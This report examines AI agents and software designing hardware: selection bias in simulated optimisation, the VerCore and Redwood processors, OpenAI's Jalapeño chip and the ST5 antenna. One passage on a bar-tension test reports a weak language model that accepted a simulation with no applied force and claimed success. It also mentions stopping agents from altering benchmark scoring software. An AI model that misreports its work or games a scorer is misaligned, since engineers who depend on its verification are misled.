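Choosing the design with the best simulated score creates a bias, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose an agent draws 100 different van brackets that would all actually fail at a load of 1,000 newtons. The simulator's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percent, so about two-thirds of them fall between 950 and 1,050 newtons. The agent picks the bracket with the highest prediction.

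The highest of 100 independent normal errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

expected overestimate = 2.5 × 5% = 12.5%

The winning bracket therefore appears to hold about 1,125 newtons, although it is no stronger than the other 99. The expected overestimate grows with the number of brackets compared, from about 8 percent for ten to 16 percent for 1,000.

Real designs differ in quality, so choosing the winner usually helps somewhat. If the brackets' true strengths also varied by 5 percent, the winner would look almost 18 percent stronger than the average bracket but would really be about 9 percent stronger, with the rest due to luck.

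The stent results contain a small amount of this luck. Starostina and colleagues made near-copies of four of their designs, thinning the struts by only 0.001 mm so that the strain should barely change, and ran each copy on a new mesh. All four copies scored slightly worse than the designs they were based on, as expected if luck had helped those designs stand out. But the largest drop was 0.003 on the strain measure, while the best design had improved on the original stent by 0.052, so luck explains very little of the gain.

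The bias would affect the wind-turbine foundation's safety more than the claimed saving. Software can calculate the weight of steel almost exactly from the drawings but can only predict whether the structure will survive a storm. A search for the lightest design that passes will tend to pick one whose strength the simulator overestimates.

Many simulator errors are systematic rather than random. On the plate, Tosca created a sharp step in the hole's edge, too fine for its coarse mesh to capture. The calculated peak stress was 95.5 megapascals on that mesh but 109.4 on a finer one, almost 15 percent higher. An optimiser can drift towards such features because the simulator underestimates the stress they cause.

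The whole simulation may also be wrong. In a separate test, Starostina and colleagues asked language models to set up their own simulation of a metal bar under tension. Most of the models usually succeeded, but the weakest succeeded in only one of nine sessions. In three others, it accepted a simulation that measured the wrong thing, such as one with no force pulling on the bar, and reported success. Chi and colleagues prevent cheating in their benchmark by stopping agents from altering the scoring software. This cannot correct a simulator that leaves out part of the physics, which is also a risk for simulated chip designs.

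### Checking the winner

The easiest check is to run a few finalists through a more detailed simulation. For the stent, a colleague ran one of the designs from the pilot sessions through an independent model that included damage to the metal and took up to 39 hours per run. This design had 25 percent less strain than the original in the simple model and 14 percent less in the detailed one. The two models used different magnesium alloys and simulated different steps, so the smaller gain may not be due to selection bias. In the detailed model, the most damaged spot also had 63 percent less damage than in the original, but damage beyond a critical level covered slightly more of the stent. The best design, which reduced strain by 32 percent, did not go through this check.

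Engineers can also hold back some load cases (particular combinations of forces) and apply them only to the finished design. The detailed stent simulation in effect provided such a test, because it included crimping, when a machine squeezes the stent onto its balloon, and the language model had worked only on the expansion. The new design took about 16 percent more force to crimp than the original, and its neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped. For the wind-turbine foundation, engineers could hold back storms in which wind and waves come from different directions.

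Neither of these checks replaces a physical test. The Zhejiang team accepts that its software cannot fully resolve breaking waves, which call for tests in a wave basin or fluid simulations that take a lot of computing power. Dongfang Electric tested its own foundation in a basin with wind, waves and currents. For the stent, a laboratory could cut several copies each of the original and new designs, then crimp and expand them all. Testing two or three runners-up as well would show how well the simulator ranks designs.

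## VerCore and Redwood: processors designed by AI but not manufactured

A mistake in a manufactured chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, so designers try to find every fault on a computer before they pay a factory to make the chip. An AI agent can do much of that work. In 2026, two start-ups used agents to design processors. Verkor's agent laid out VerCore, a small general-purpose processor, in 12 hours. Architect Labs' system designed Redwood, a processor that runs AI models in robots and drones, in under two weeks.

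### From specification to silicon

Chip development starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must be, and how much power and area it may use. Engineers turn this into register-transfer level code, or RTL, in a language such as Verilog. RTL looks like software, but it describes circuits that all operate at once. At each tick of the clock, data moves from one set of registers, which are small storage circuits, through some logic to the next set.

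In verification, engineers check that the RTL does what the specification requires. They write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to the simulated design and compare its outputs with those of a trusted model. Verification often accounts for more than half the money spent on a chip, according to *Design Conductor*, Verkor's report on VerCore (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

Software then converts the RTL into logic gates, positions the gates and draws the wires between them. It uses a design kit, a set of files that describes a factory's transistors and its rules for arranging them. The slowest path between two registers limits the clock speed, because a signal has to arrive before the next tick. If a path is too slow, engineers change the layout or the RTL and try again.

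Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the factory, which makes masks, the stencils that print the circuits onto silicon. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks for a leading 2 nm process costs more than $30 million. When the chips come back, engineers test them, and a serious fault means a "re-spin" with new masks.

Before tape-out, engineers can also load a design onto an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose logic they can reconfigure repeatedly. This tests the logic on real hardware, but it cannot show how fast the planned chip will run, how much power it will use or whether the factory can make it.

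### VerCore's 12 hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, uses several language-model sessions that write code, run design software and delegate work to one another. It received a 219-word requirements document, some manuals, a compiler and Spike, a simulator that shows how a correct RISC-V processor behaves. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a list of the commands that a processor must execute.

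The document specified much of the design. It called for a five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line: while the processor carries out one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. The document also set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average and a target clock of 1.6 GHz. The goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues found that they had to be this precise because, without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a processor that was much slower at jumping from one part of a program to another.

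The agent wrote a design proposal and worked through examples of it cycle by cycle. It then wrote each module and a testbench for it, combined the modules, and ran whole programs on the simulated processor, comparing the results with Spike's.

One of these comparisons exposed a bug. The test program contained a jump, which tells the processor to skip ahead to a later instruction. By the time VerCore carried out the jump, its pipeline had already fetched the instruction right after it. VerCore should have discarded that instruction but executed it instead. As a result, VerCore wrote a number to register 5 at a point where Spike had written a different number to register 2.

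The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and compared the two lists of register writes. It then followed the jump through the pipeline. VerCore had recognised the jump correctly, so the agent traced the fault to the logic that should clear unwanted instructions. It changed the design, tested it again, and started improving the speed only when every test program matched Spike.

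This diagnosis was much easier than most because Spike supplied the correct result for every instruction, so the agent could see exactly where VerCore went wrong. The engineers who investigated the Airbus A380's cracked rib feet had no such record. Comparing VerCore with Spike also checks only what the processor computes, so it would not reveal a slow wire or a manufacturing defect.

To raise the clock speed, the agent read timing reports from the layout software and revised the RTL. It built one version that lost one clock cycle at each jump and another that lost two, produced a layout for each, and kept the one-cycle version because it performed better. It also designed a multiplier that could run at 2.57 GHz by itself, although the requirements did not describe one. Some of its reasoning was poor. It once assumed that fewer lines of code would mean a shorter signal path, a mistake a software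 programmer might make. The agent used the timing reports to correct such errors, but each one took time and computing.

The best version of VerCore reached 1.48 GHz and a CoreMark score of 3,261 in simulation. Verkor compares this with the Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop processor from 2011. VerCore's layout is about as wide as a human hair. It contains no caches, the fast memories that keep a processor supplied with data, so the score also depends on how the simulation modelled them. The agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit for an imagined 7 nm process, so engineers would have to redo the layout with a commercial kit before anyone could make the chip.

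Design Conductor can keep working indefinitely, but Verkor stopped it after it had used a certain number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The 12 hours therefore reflect Verkor's limit, not how long the agent needed to meet its requirements. The clock speed was still 7.5 percent below the target, and the goal of "the highest possible score" has no endpoint, so VerCore would not count as a complete loop even if simulation were enough.

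The amount of computing used to design VerCore is also unclear. Krishna and colleagues write that the system must be able to work across "many tens of billions of tokens" but give no count for VerCore. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* applies that phrase to VerCore itself.

### How hard the task was

Hsu, an independent researcher, soon did something similar using two publicly available Claude models on one desktop computer, as reported in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (2026). Four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes in total and would have cost $9.80 at the models' public prices. The agent first designed a simple processor that finishes each instruction before starting the next, then a five-stage one. It laid out the five-stage processor with ASAP7 at 1.50 GHz. When Hsu set a tighter target without allowing changes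 to the RTL, the layout missed the target but could run at 1.55 GHz.

The comparison with VerCore is loose because Hsu wrote longer specifications, left out the multiplier, reported no CoreMark score and ran each design once. The agent also adapted the settings for the ASAP7 layout from an example RISC-V processor that came with the design software. All four designs passed the same 40 standard tests, but the check against Spike was weaker than Verkor's because it compared the number of instructions in each test instead of every result. Still, Hsu's experiment suggests that a public model can take a small RISC-V processor through most of the design steps that VerCore went through, and that 12 hours is not especially fast for the job.

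Small RISC-V processors are also a common exercise, and many designs are freely available online. Critics pointed out that the models behind Design Conductor had probably seen some of them in training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but they describe the system that built VerCore as more a skilled implementer than a true designer.

A newer version of the agent had a better test in spring 2026, when it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory. Google had announced TurboQuant on 24 March, and Verkor knew of no hardware for it. In about 80 hours, the agent designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and laid it out for an FPGA at 125 MHz. In simulation, its results differed slightly from those of the reference software. Most of the differences came from deliberate rounding to save space, but one came from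 an overly inaccurate formula for exponentials, which the agent replaced. Finding this error took more judgement than finding the VerCore bug, because a mismatch did not necessarily mean that something was wrong.

Verkor's servers could simulate the full language model with only 64 tokens of text, though Krishna and colleagues wanted to try 32,000. Verkor also instructed the agent to ignore error conditions, which a commercial product would have to handle.

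A new design can look better than it is if its specification leaves out features. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* describes tests of five OpenAI models on two open-source RISC-V processors. The models had to make each processor faster by improving the existing RTL, or design a replacement from written requirements. All five scored higher when they designed a replacement. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because the new designs could omit features such as performance counters, which do little for speed in the tests. It adds that a more realistic test would require those features, limit the chip's area more tightly and check the timing after physical layout.

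### Redwood's two weeks

Architect Labs attempted a more complicated product. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification and the AI system produced everything below it. This included the RTL, the tests, mathematical proofs about the design, the firmware that controls the chip and the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic. The work took less than two weeks, not counting time spent on the specification. A low-power version, Redwood Nano, runs Llama and Qwen language models on an FPGA.

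The tests reached 95 percent coverage in every block of the design. Coverage is the share of the code, or of a list of planned situations, that the tests exercise. It does not measure whether the design responded correctly. Because the AI system wrote both the RTL and the tests, it could have misread the specification the same way in both, and the tests would still have passed. Spike gave VerCore some protection against this, and running real language models on the FPGA gave Redwood some, since serious arithmetic errors would probably have garbled the models' output.

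The first RTL that the system moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no bugs, according to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This suggests that the simulation was accurate, but it also means that the system had no hardware failure to diagnose at this step.

Architect Labs also reports that when the specification changed, the system updated the design, verified it again and had it running on the FPGA in under 48 hours. How impressive this is depends on the change, because enlarging a memory is far easier than adding a new kind of arithmetic. The system was also responding to a new requirement, not repairing a design that had failed a test. If it can make substantial changes this quickly, that could still be more useful than the two-week figure, because customers often change their minds during a project. The speed applies only until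 tape-out, because loading a revised design onto an FPGA costs almost nothing, while revising a manufactured chip requires new masks and another wait for the factory.

In another experiment, Architect Labs ran a Qwen model on Redwood and used it to look for improvements to Redwood. The model found several ways to improve the timing and the arithmetic programs. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the technology they run on. However, the model made only narrow optimisations within a larger design system.

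### The projected 3.4-fold advantage

Architect Labs claims that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. That figure compares a measured Jetson with a Redwood chip that does not exist. On the FPGA, Redwood Nano generated 12.1 tokens a second with a small Qwen model, iXBT reports, while the Jetson managed 28. The company projects that a version made with Samsung's 8 nm process would generate 49 tokens a second and use 1.335 watts, compared with the Jetson's 2.59 watts. It would then be 1.75 times as fast on about half the power:

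1.75 × (2.59 / 1.335) ≈ 3.4

The projection starts from measurements of the FPGA version (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The FPGA ran at 250 MHz and the Jetson at 1,020 MHz. Scaling Redwood's measured 12.1 tokens a second up to the Jetson's clock speed gives 12.1 × 1,020 / 250, or about 49 tokens a second, which matches the projection. Whatever method Architect Labs used, a real chip would have to run about four times as fast as the FPGA to reach that rate, and its memory would have to be fast enough to support it.

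Such estimates can change substantially before a design is final. Frostbite, a general-purpose processor that Architect Labs' agents designed after Redwood, reached 800 MHz in an early estimate but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. Its early power estimates were off by up to almost 250 percent, until an automated process adjusted them to within 5 percent of those for the detailed circuit design. If Redwood's clock speed fell by the same proportion, the processor would generate about 31 tokens a second, barely more than the Jetson. Its efficiency would fall less, because a slower clock also uses less power.

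Frostbite also shows the selection bias that affects simulated structures. In simulation, it did 6.02 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core on the 10 programs the agents used to tune the design, but 3.83 times as much on 15 programs held back until the end. Architect Labs reported both figures but has not named the conventional core.

Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027 with twice the performance of the current Super version, according to Buntz. Redwood may therefore compete with a much better product by the time a factory makes it.

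### Twelve hours against 18 to 36 months

Krishna and colleagues write that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and hundreds of engineers, and costs more than $400 million. Tom's Hardware compared VerCore's 12 hours with those 18 to 36 months and called the agent orders of magnitude faster. The comparison implies that the agent is 1,100 to 2,200 times as fast, but the two projects have little in common.

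The commercial schedule is for a chip that may contain many processor cores, along with caches, memory controllers and connections to other devices. VerCore is one simple core with no caches. Commercial engineers also have to test how these parts work together in rare situations, because a software update cannot repair a faulty wire in a chip that has been sold, whereas VerCore's agent ran a set of test programs. The commercial schedule also includes producing a working chip, while the time reported for VerCore ends at a layout for a hypothetical factory. A fairer baseline would be a small team working with the same software and specification to the same endpoint, but Verkor did not test one.

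Verkor's forecast is much more modest than the headline comparison. Krishna and colleagues expect that teams using Design Conductor will be able to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, about six times as fast as now. They recognise that an agent has to cover every stage up to the finished layout to save that much time, because any stage it leaves out would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Manufacturing and testing the chips after tape-out would still take as long as before.

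The forecast also assumes that experts stay involved. Krishna and colleagues consider it "critical to have experienced human architects" guiding such systems, because the models make poor early choices and underestimate how much work some changes need. Tom's Hardware reports that the Verkor team expects a production-ready chip to need five to ten experts. It adds that computing needs grow faster than a design's complexity, which would make large chips disproportionately expensive. Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic about larger designs. Their agent also fixed faults in a more complex processor with 13 pipeline stages, and they see the supply of experienced architects as the main limit.

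Even the newer agent had some human help. Verkor first asked it for an adder with a target of 500 MHz. People later switched to a different FPGA and raised the target to 800 MHz, and the agent reached 896 MHz. Changing the goal during the work is a human intervention, even if it takes little effort.

### Who approves the design in commercial tools

Most companies that sell chip-design software leave the main decisions to engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, engineers using early AI tools such as Synopsys's DSO.ai set the limits, run the software, study the results and choose what to try next. The AI searches for a better arrangement of a design people have already made. Newer agents can run several tools in sequence and revise the RTL themselves, but people still decide what the chip is for.

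Cognichip, a start-up that launched its own system in September 2026, gives the AI a larger share of the work. Its models can write a specification, produce and verify the RTL, and estimate the chip's speed, power and area. Cognichip's chief product officer said in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the models develop several alternatives and engineers select the one they prefer. This gives engineers control over the product, but they depend on the system's own verification to know whether each alternative works.

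OpenAI has worked in a similar way with the chip maker AMD. OpenAI's model rewrote parts of AMD's main graphics processor and used Synopsys software to check that each rewritten part behaved as before. Speed, power or area improved by up to 14 percent over a heavily optimised baseline. AMD put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacture and kept others for later versions. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model to use Synopsys's software as an expert would.

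Cadence, Synopsys's main rival, introduced a series of chip-design agents during 2026 and now plans to make them fully autonomous, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design*. Even if an agent can do all the engineering, a company may want a person to approve the tape-out, since somebody has to accept the risk of paying for masks that turn out to be useless.

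### Neither design has been taped out

Neither Verkor nor Architect Labs has announced a tape-out of these processors. Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced in July that an FPGA version of VerCore was fully operational and that Embedder's AI agent was writing firmware for it. They call this testing on "real silicon". An FPGA is made of silicon, but the phrase could suggest that a factory has made VerCore. Embedder's chief executive also said that chip design now takes a day and that firmware is the next bottleneck.

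Redwood still runs only on an FPGA. Its efficiency projection assumes Samsung's process, but Architect Labs is working towards manufacture at TSMC in Taiwan, so the company will need new estimates before it has a chip to measure. Those measurements may also lead to revisions, since Siemens' survey found that the first manufactured version of a chip is rarely good enough for production.

A small design can reach tape-out (submission for manufacture) quickly if its maker accepts a less advanced manufacturing process. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of AI agents and submitted a chip within five weeks of starting. It went on a community shuttle, a production run in which many designers share the cost of the masks. The five weeks do not include the wait for the chips or any testing of them.

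## Jalapeño: an AI-assisted chip that was manufactured and tested

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom designed Jalapeño for inference, which means running trained AI models. The chip has gone further than VerCore or Redwood because it has been manufactured and OpenAI has run AI models on it. OpenAI says its own models helped the team finish the design in nine months. Tests of the finished chip show that it works, but they cannot show how much AI shortened the design time.

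### From the first hires to working chips

OpenAI began design work in mid-2024, when it started hiring a hardware team, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. By late 2024 OpenAI had a concept for the chip's architecture, the overall plan of its parts and how they work together. The team grew from 20 to 40 people as the work picked up, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Verge Today's *Openai in house chip development*. It averaged fewer than 100 people over the whole project, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

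The team sent the final design to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in November 2025 and received the first chips in May 2026. In June, OpenAI (2026) reported that samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the clock speed and power planned for production.

OpenAI published performance figures on 25 August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). On three openly available language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as Nvidia's Blackwell chips and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. Shan and colleagues watched test runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with Rubin's published July results, Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power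 and about the same number per dollar.

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expects a limited number of Jalapeño systems to be in place by the end of 2026 and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues report that most production is planned for the end of 2027. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* described the first deployments as still to come, and OpenAI had not announced any by early December.

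### What the models designed

OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025. The team started with o3-mini and moved to stronger internal models as they became available, including some that specialise in chip design.

The best-documented work is on arithmetic circuits. The models tried different logic for the same calculation and different ways of dividing it between clock cycles. Tom's Hardware lists the improvements OpenAI announced in August at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. OpenAI gave a newer estimate for the vector unit in November.

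| Part of the chip | Improvement over the human design |
| --- | --- |
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers | 56% |
| Circuit that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers | 21% |
| Circuit that keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% |
| Matrix unit, which multiplies large grids of numbers | 10% less area |
| Vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers | 8% less area (August), 13% (November) |

The first three figures combine power, performance and area, so the multiplier did not necessarily become 56 percent smaller. The November figure for the vector unit covers only the area of its standard logic cells, which may explain why it differs from the August figure. OpenAI calls these changes "silicon proven", meaning the circuits worked on the manufactured chip.

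The models were also part of a larger loop in which engineers simulated AI workloads on the design, checked its correctness and layout, changed the RTL and repeated the process. They were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Late changes are normally risky because engineers have to verify the design again, so faster verification may have let the team keep improving the chip for longer.

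Much of this work used XLS, an open-source tool originally from Google. Engineers describe a circuit in a language close to an ordinary programming language, and XLS converts it to Verilog. This suited language models, which were much better at tasks that resembled software, OpenAI's Chris Leary explains in Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*. Towards the end of the project, OpenAI's newest models could work directly in Verilog and were close to running some of the design tools by themselves, Infobae reports.

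### What people did

People were responsible for the architecture. They chose a single large computing die surrounded by fast memory, and placed each group of processing cores next to its own slice of that memory so data wouldn't have to travel far. They also avoided some difficult technologies, such as chip stacking. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, calls these choices "pragmatic trade-offs" in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*.

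AI contributed much less to the physical design, where Broadcom and human engineers did most of the work. Broadcom also supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. Before tape-out, the team used standard commercial software to check signal timing and electrical interference. Ho said there was "no real alternative" to those tools for the final checks.

OpenAI started designing Jalapeño without a complete specification. Its engineers said at Hot Chips that the specification took shape during the design loop. This approach is sensible when AI models keep changing, but it means that Jalapeño's development was not a complete loop, even setting aside the work people did.

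### Programming the finished chip

A new chip also needs kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on that hardware. When the first chips arrived, the team had internal models improve a kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. In about 40 hours, the kernel's speed rose from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent.

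That is an improvement of almost 290 times, but the starting point was extremely slow. OpenAI's comparison with human experts is more informative. For selected parts of one language model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. OpenAI notes that these figures apply only to those parts, so the whole model would speed up by less.

Here the AI could revise its work after tests on real hardware, without waiting for a factory. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5 percent of measurements. They say that people took part in the early kernel work, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, later wrote kernels for the Chinese model DeepSeek without help from the company's kernel engineers. This comes closer to a complete loop than anything else in the project. To count as one, the 40-hour run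 would need a speed target set beforehand and a record of any human help.

Faster programming could shorten the wait between getting the first chips and putting them to use. OpenAI got three language models running at high performance within two months, though they were not in its original plan. Nvidia's Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, but Shan and colleagues judge that Jalapeño's software matured faster.

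### The revised silicon

OpenAI's August test results all came from A0, the first version of Jalapeño's silicon. By 25 August 2026, a revised version, B0, was in the factory. Shan and colleagues report that B0 does roughly 25 percent more work per watt, but this was presumably a prediction, since the factory had not yet finished B0.

Tom's Hardware considers a 25 percent gain closer to what a new chip generation brings than to what a revision brings, and suggests that the designers may have overlooked something in A0. It adds that it is "anyone's guess" whether AI or people were at fault.

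A0 may not have had a serious fault, however. It ran at its planned speed and power. Engineers had six months to keep improving the design between A0's tape-out and the arrival of the first chips. They then had less than four months to measure A0, work out what to change and send B0 to the factory. Some of the 25 percent could therefore come from ideas that were ready before anyone had tested a chip.

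At least one change in B0 probably came from using A0. Engineers had limited tracing on A0, meaning they could record little of what the chip was doing as it ran a program. B0 improves tracing substantially, and Shan and colleagues think that experience with A0 contributed to this. OpenAI and Broadcom have not disclosed who diagnosed A0's shortcomings or designed the remedies, so Jalapeño is an example of revision after physical tests, but not yet of revision by an AI system.

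### Nine, 16 or 30 months

OpenAI's June announcement gave two different endpoints for the chip's nine-month development. The summary described a chip "developed from design to production in nine months", while the main text counted nine months from initial design to tape-out. The August article used only the tape-out endpoint. The difference matters because production had still not begun in June, seven months after tape-out.

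The start is also later than "initial design" suggests. At Hot Chips, OpenAI counted the nine months from the first RTL, which puts the start around February 2025, after the team had been developing the architecture for some time. (Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as saying that the work started in November 2025, but this must be a slip or refer to something else, because that was the month of the tape-out.)

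Different start and end points give very different cycle times for the same chip:

| Start | Finish | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | First chips, May 2026 | About 22 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | First deployment, planned for the end of 2026 | About 30 months |
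| First hiring, mid-2024 | Most of the production, planned for the end of 2027 | About 42 months |

If OpenAI deploys B0 instead of A0, even the time to tape-out becomes ambiguous, because the deployed design would have taken up to 18 months from the first RTL to its final tape-out.

Jalapeño took about a year to go from concept, in late 2024, to tape-out. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says a comparable chip usually takes two to three years, so Jalapeño was 2 to 3 times as fast. The article's own comparison implies 2.7 to 4 times, because it uses the nine-month figure, which doesn't cover the whole period from concept to tape-out.

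Ho puts the old norm at 18 months to two years. If that period also runs from the first RTL to tape-out, OpenAI was 2 to 2.7 times as fast. If it runs from the first hiring, OpenAI's comparable time is 16 months, which makes it 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

The advantage also shrinks if development time is measured until customers can use the product. Broadcom's network switches take around three years from initial design to release, according to Tech Brew (2025). Jalapeño would take about two years from its architecture concept to first deployment, if OpenAI keeps to its schedule. A switch is a different kind of product, so this is only a rough comparison.

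Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin to customers in August 2026, about ten months after tape-out, while Jalapeño will need at least 13. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists the work that remains after tape-out, including testing the silicon, raising the share of usable chips, assembling whole systems and maturing the software. Unlike established chip companies, which have done all of this many times, OpenAI was doing it for the first time.

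### Other reasons for the speed

OpenAI credits the nine-month schedule to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise and the use of AI models. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. They also write that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made practical design decisions and has an exceptionally strong team, so the result "comes as no surprise". If those advantages would have produced a fast schedule without AI, the schedule is weak evidence that AI sped up the work.

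Experience is one likely cause. Ho previously worked on Google's AI chips, and a team that has built similar products knows which ideas to avoid. Simpler design choices also save time, whether a person or an AI writes the RTL.

It is harder to judge how much of Jalapeño's design was reused. The website Live in the Future argues that Broadcom brought a library of tested circuits and layouts from its work on chips for Google and Meta, and so "started from Google's finish line". Ho says that OpenAI was "starting from scratch", without a line of existing code. Both can be true, since OpenAI could have written new RTL for the processing cores while Broadcom reused parts of the connections and its methods for physical design. Live in the Future's argument is plausible but unproven, because it does not identify any circuit that Jalapeño reused.

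Money and a partner such as Broadcom are not enough by themselves. Broadcom also contributed to Meta's chip, and Shan and colleagues note that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have struggled to make progress despite starting much earlier. The remaining possible explanations are AI, a better team and simpler choices, and OpenAI had all three at once.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives the most specific estimate of the time AI saved. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he says that the models took weeks off the schedule, and that human designers could have found the same improvements but would have needed another month. A month would explain only a small part of the nine to 15 months between Jalapeño's schedule and Ho's old norm. But Brockman was talking about circuit improvements, and the models may have saved more time in verification and coding.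 He later told CNBC that the total time saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports.

### Separating AI from the rest

The clearest test would be for the same team to design the same chip twice, with and without AI, but nobody will pay for that. A company could instead take several dozen similar circuits, randomly assign half of them to engineers who use AI, and time how long each takes to pass the same checks. The team, budget and partner would be the same for both groups. This would measure the time saved on each circuit, but engineers would still have to work out whether those circuits were delaying the tape-out.

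In OpenAI's work on AMD's graphics processor, the models started from an already optimised design, which rules out some of the other explanations. OpenAI says the improvements amount to about a year's progress in less than five months. But the year is an estimate of how long AMD's design would otherwise have taken to improve that much, and AMD has not said that the chip will be ready any earlier.

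Jalapeño's successor, which is approaching tape-out, will not show whether AI shortens development either. Its team has more experience, a first chip to build on and better AI models, and any of these could shorten the schedule. Ho expects future chips to take less time to develop with AI than without it, but does not promise nine months again. Ho also doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back, because a chip only 2 percent better would not justify replacing the ones already in its data centres.

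## An antenna, a rocket engine and a circuit board: machine-made designs that were built

People and AI models worked so closely on Jalapeño that nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. The division is clearer for smaller objects shaped mostly by software. NASA launched one, an antenna, in 2006. The Dubai company LEAP 71 has test-fired software-designed rocket engines since 2024, and in late 2025 the start-up Quilter switched on a computer whose circuit boards its software had largely laid out.

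### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic field. A contractor designed a conventional antenna for them, with four wires wound into a helix. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design an alternative.

An evolutionary search starts with random designs and scores each one in a simulator. It keeps the better designs, alters and combines them to make new ones, and repeats this for many generations. For ST5, each design was a set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The program followed the instructions to build one arm, then copied it three times at right angles to make a four-armed antenna.

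The score, F, was a product of three numbers, and lower was better:

F = reflection × gain error × weak spots

Reflection measures how much power bounces back from the antenna instead of radiating. Gain error measures how far the signal strength is from its target in the required directions, and weak spots is the number of directions in which the signal falls below the minimum. F is the product of these three terms, so cutting any one by 10 percent cuts F by 10 percent.

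The computer took about 10 hours to produce the initial design, according to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*. But Linden and colleagues needed about three months to set up the search and get their first antenna from it. They had to choose the type of antenna, the building instructions and how to score the designs.

While that antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a usable signal within 40 degrees of its axis, which the four-armed design could not provide because its symmetry cancelled the signal along the axis. The engineers switched to a single arm. They also changed the score to favour an even signal around the axis, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

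The team also banned branching wires from the new search because it had struggled to make them precisely enough. A physical problem prompted this revision, but people diagnosed the problem and changed the rules.

The team had a new antenna design and prototype within a month of the change of orbit. Measurements in a radio test chamber confirmed that the antenna met the requirements. It launched on 22 March 2006 and worked throughout the mission. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

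ST5 has an unusually good baseline because the contractor designed and built an antenna for the same mission. The contractor's antenna took about five person-months, compared with three for the evolved one. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38 percent efficiency, while a pair of evolved ones reached 93 percent. However, the labour figures come from one project each, and nobody timed the contractor on the redesign, where the evolutionary search seems to have helped most.

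### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71 calls its design system, Noyron, a "Large Computational Engineering Model". Unlike a large language model, Noyron uses physics and engineering rules that its developers wrote, and applies them to a set of requirements to produce an engine's geometry. A rule might, for example, narrow the cooling channels where the wall gets hottest so that the coolant flows faster there. In *LEAP 71 tests two 3D printed methane rocket engines in weeks*, co-founder Lin Kayser describes Noyron as an attempt "to comprehensively encode the process of engineering".

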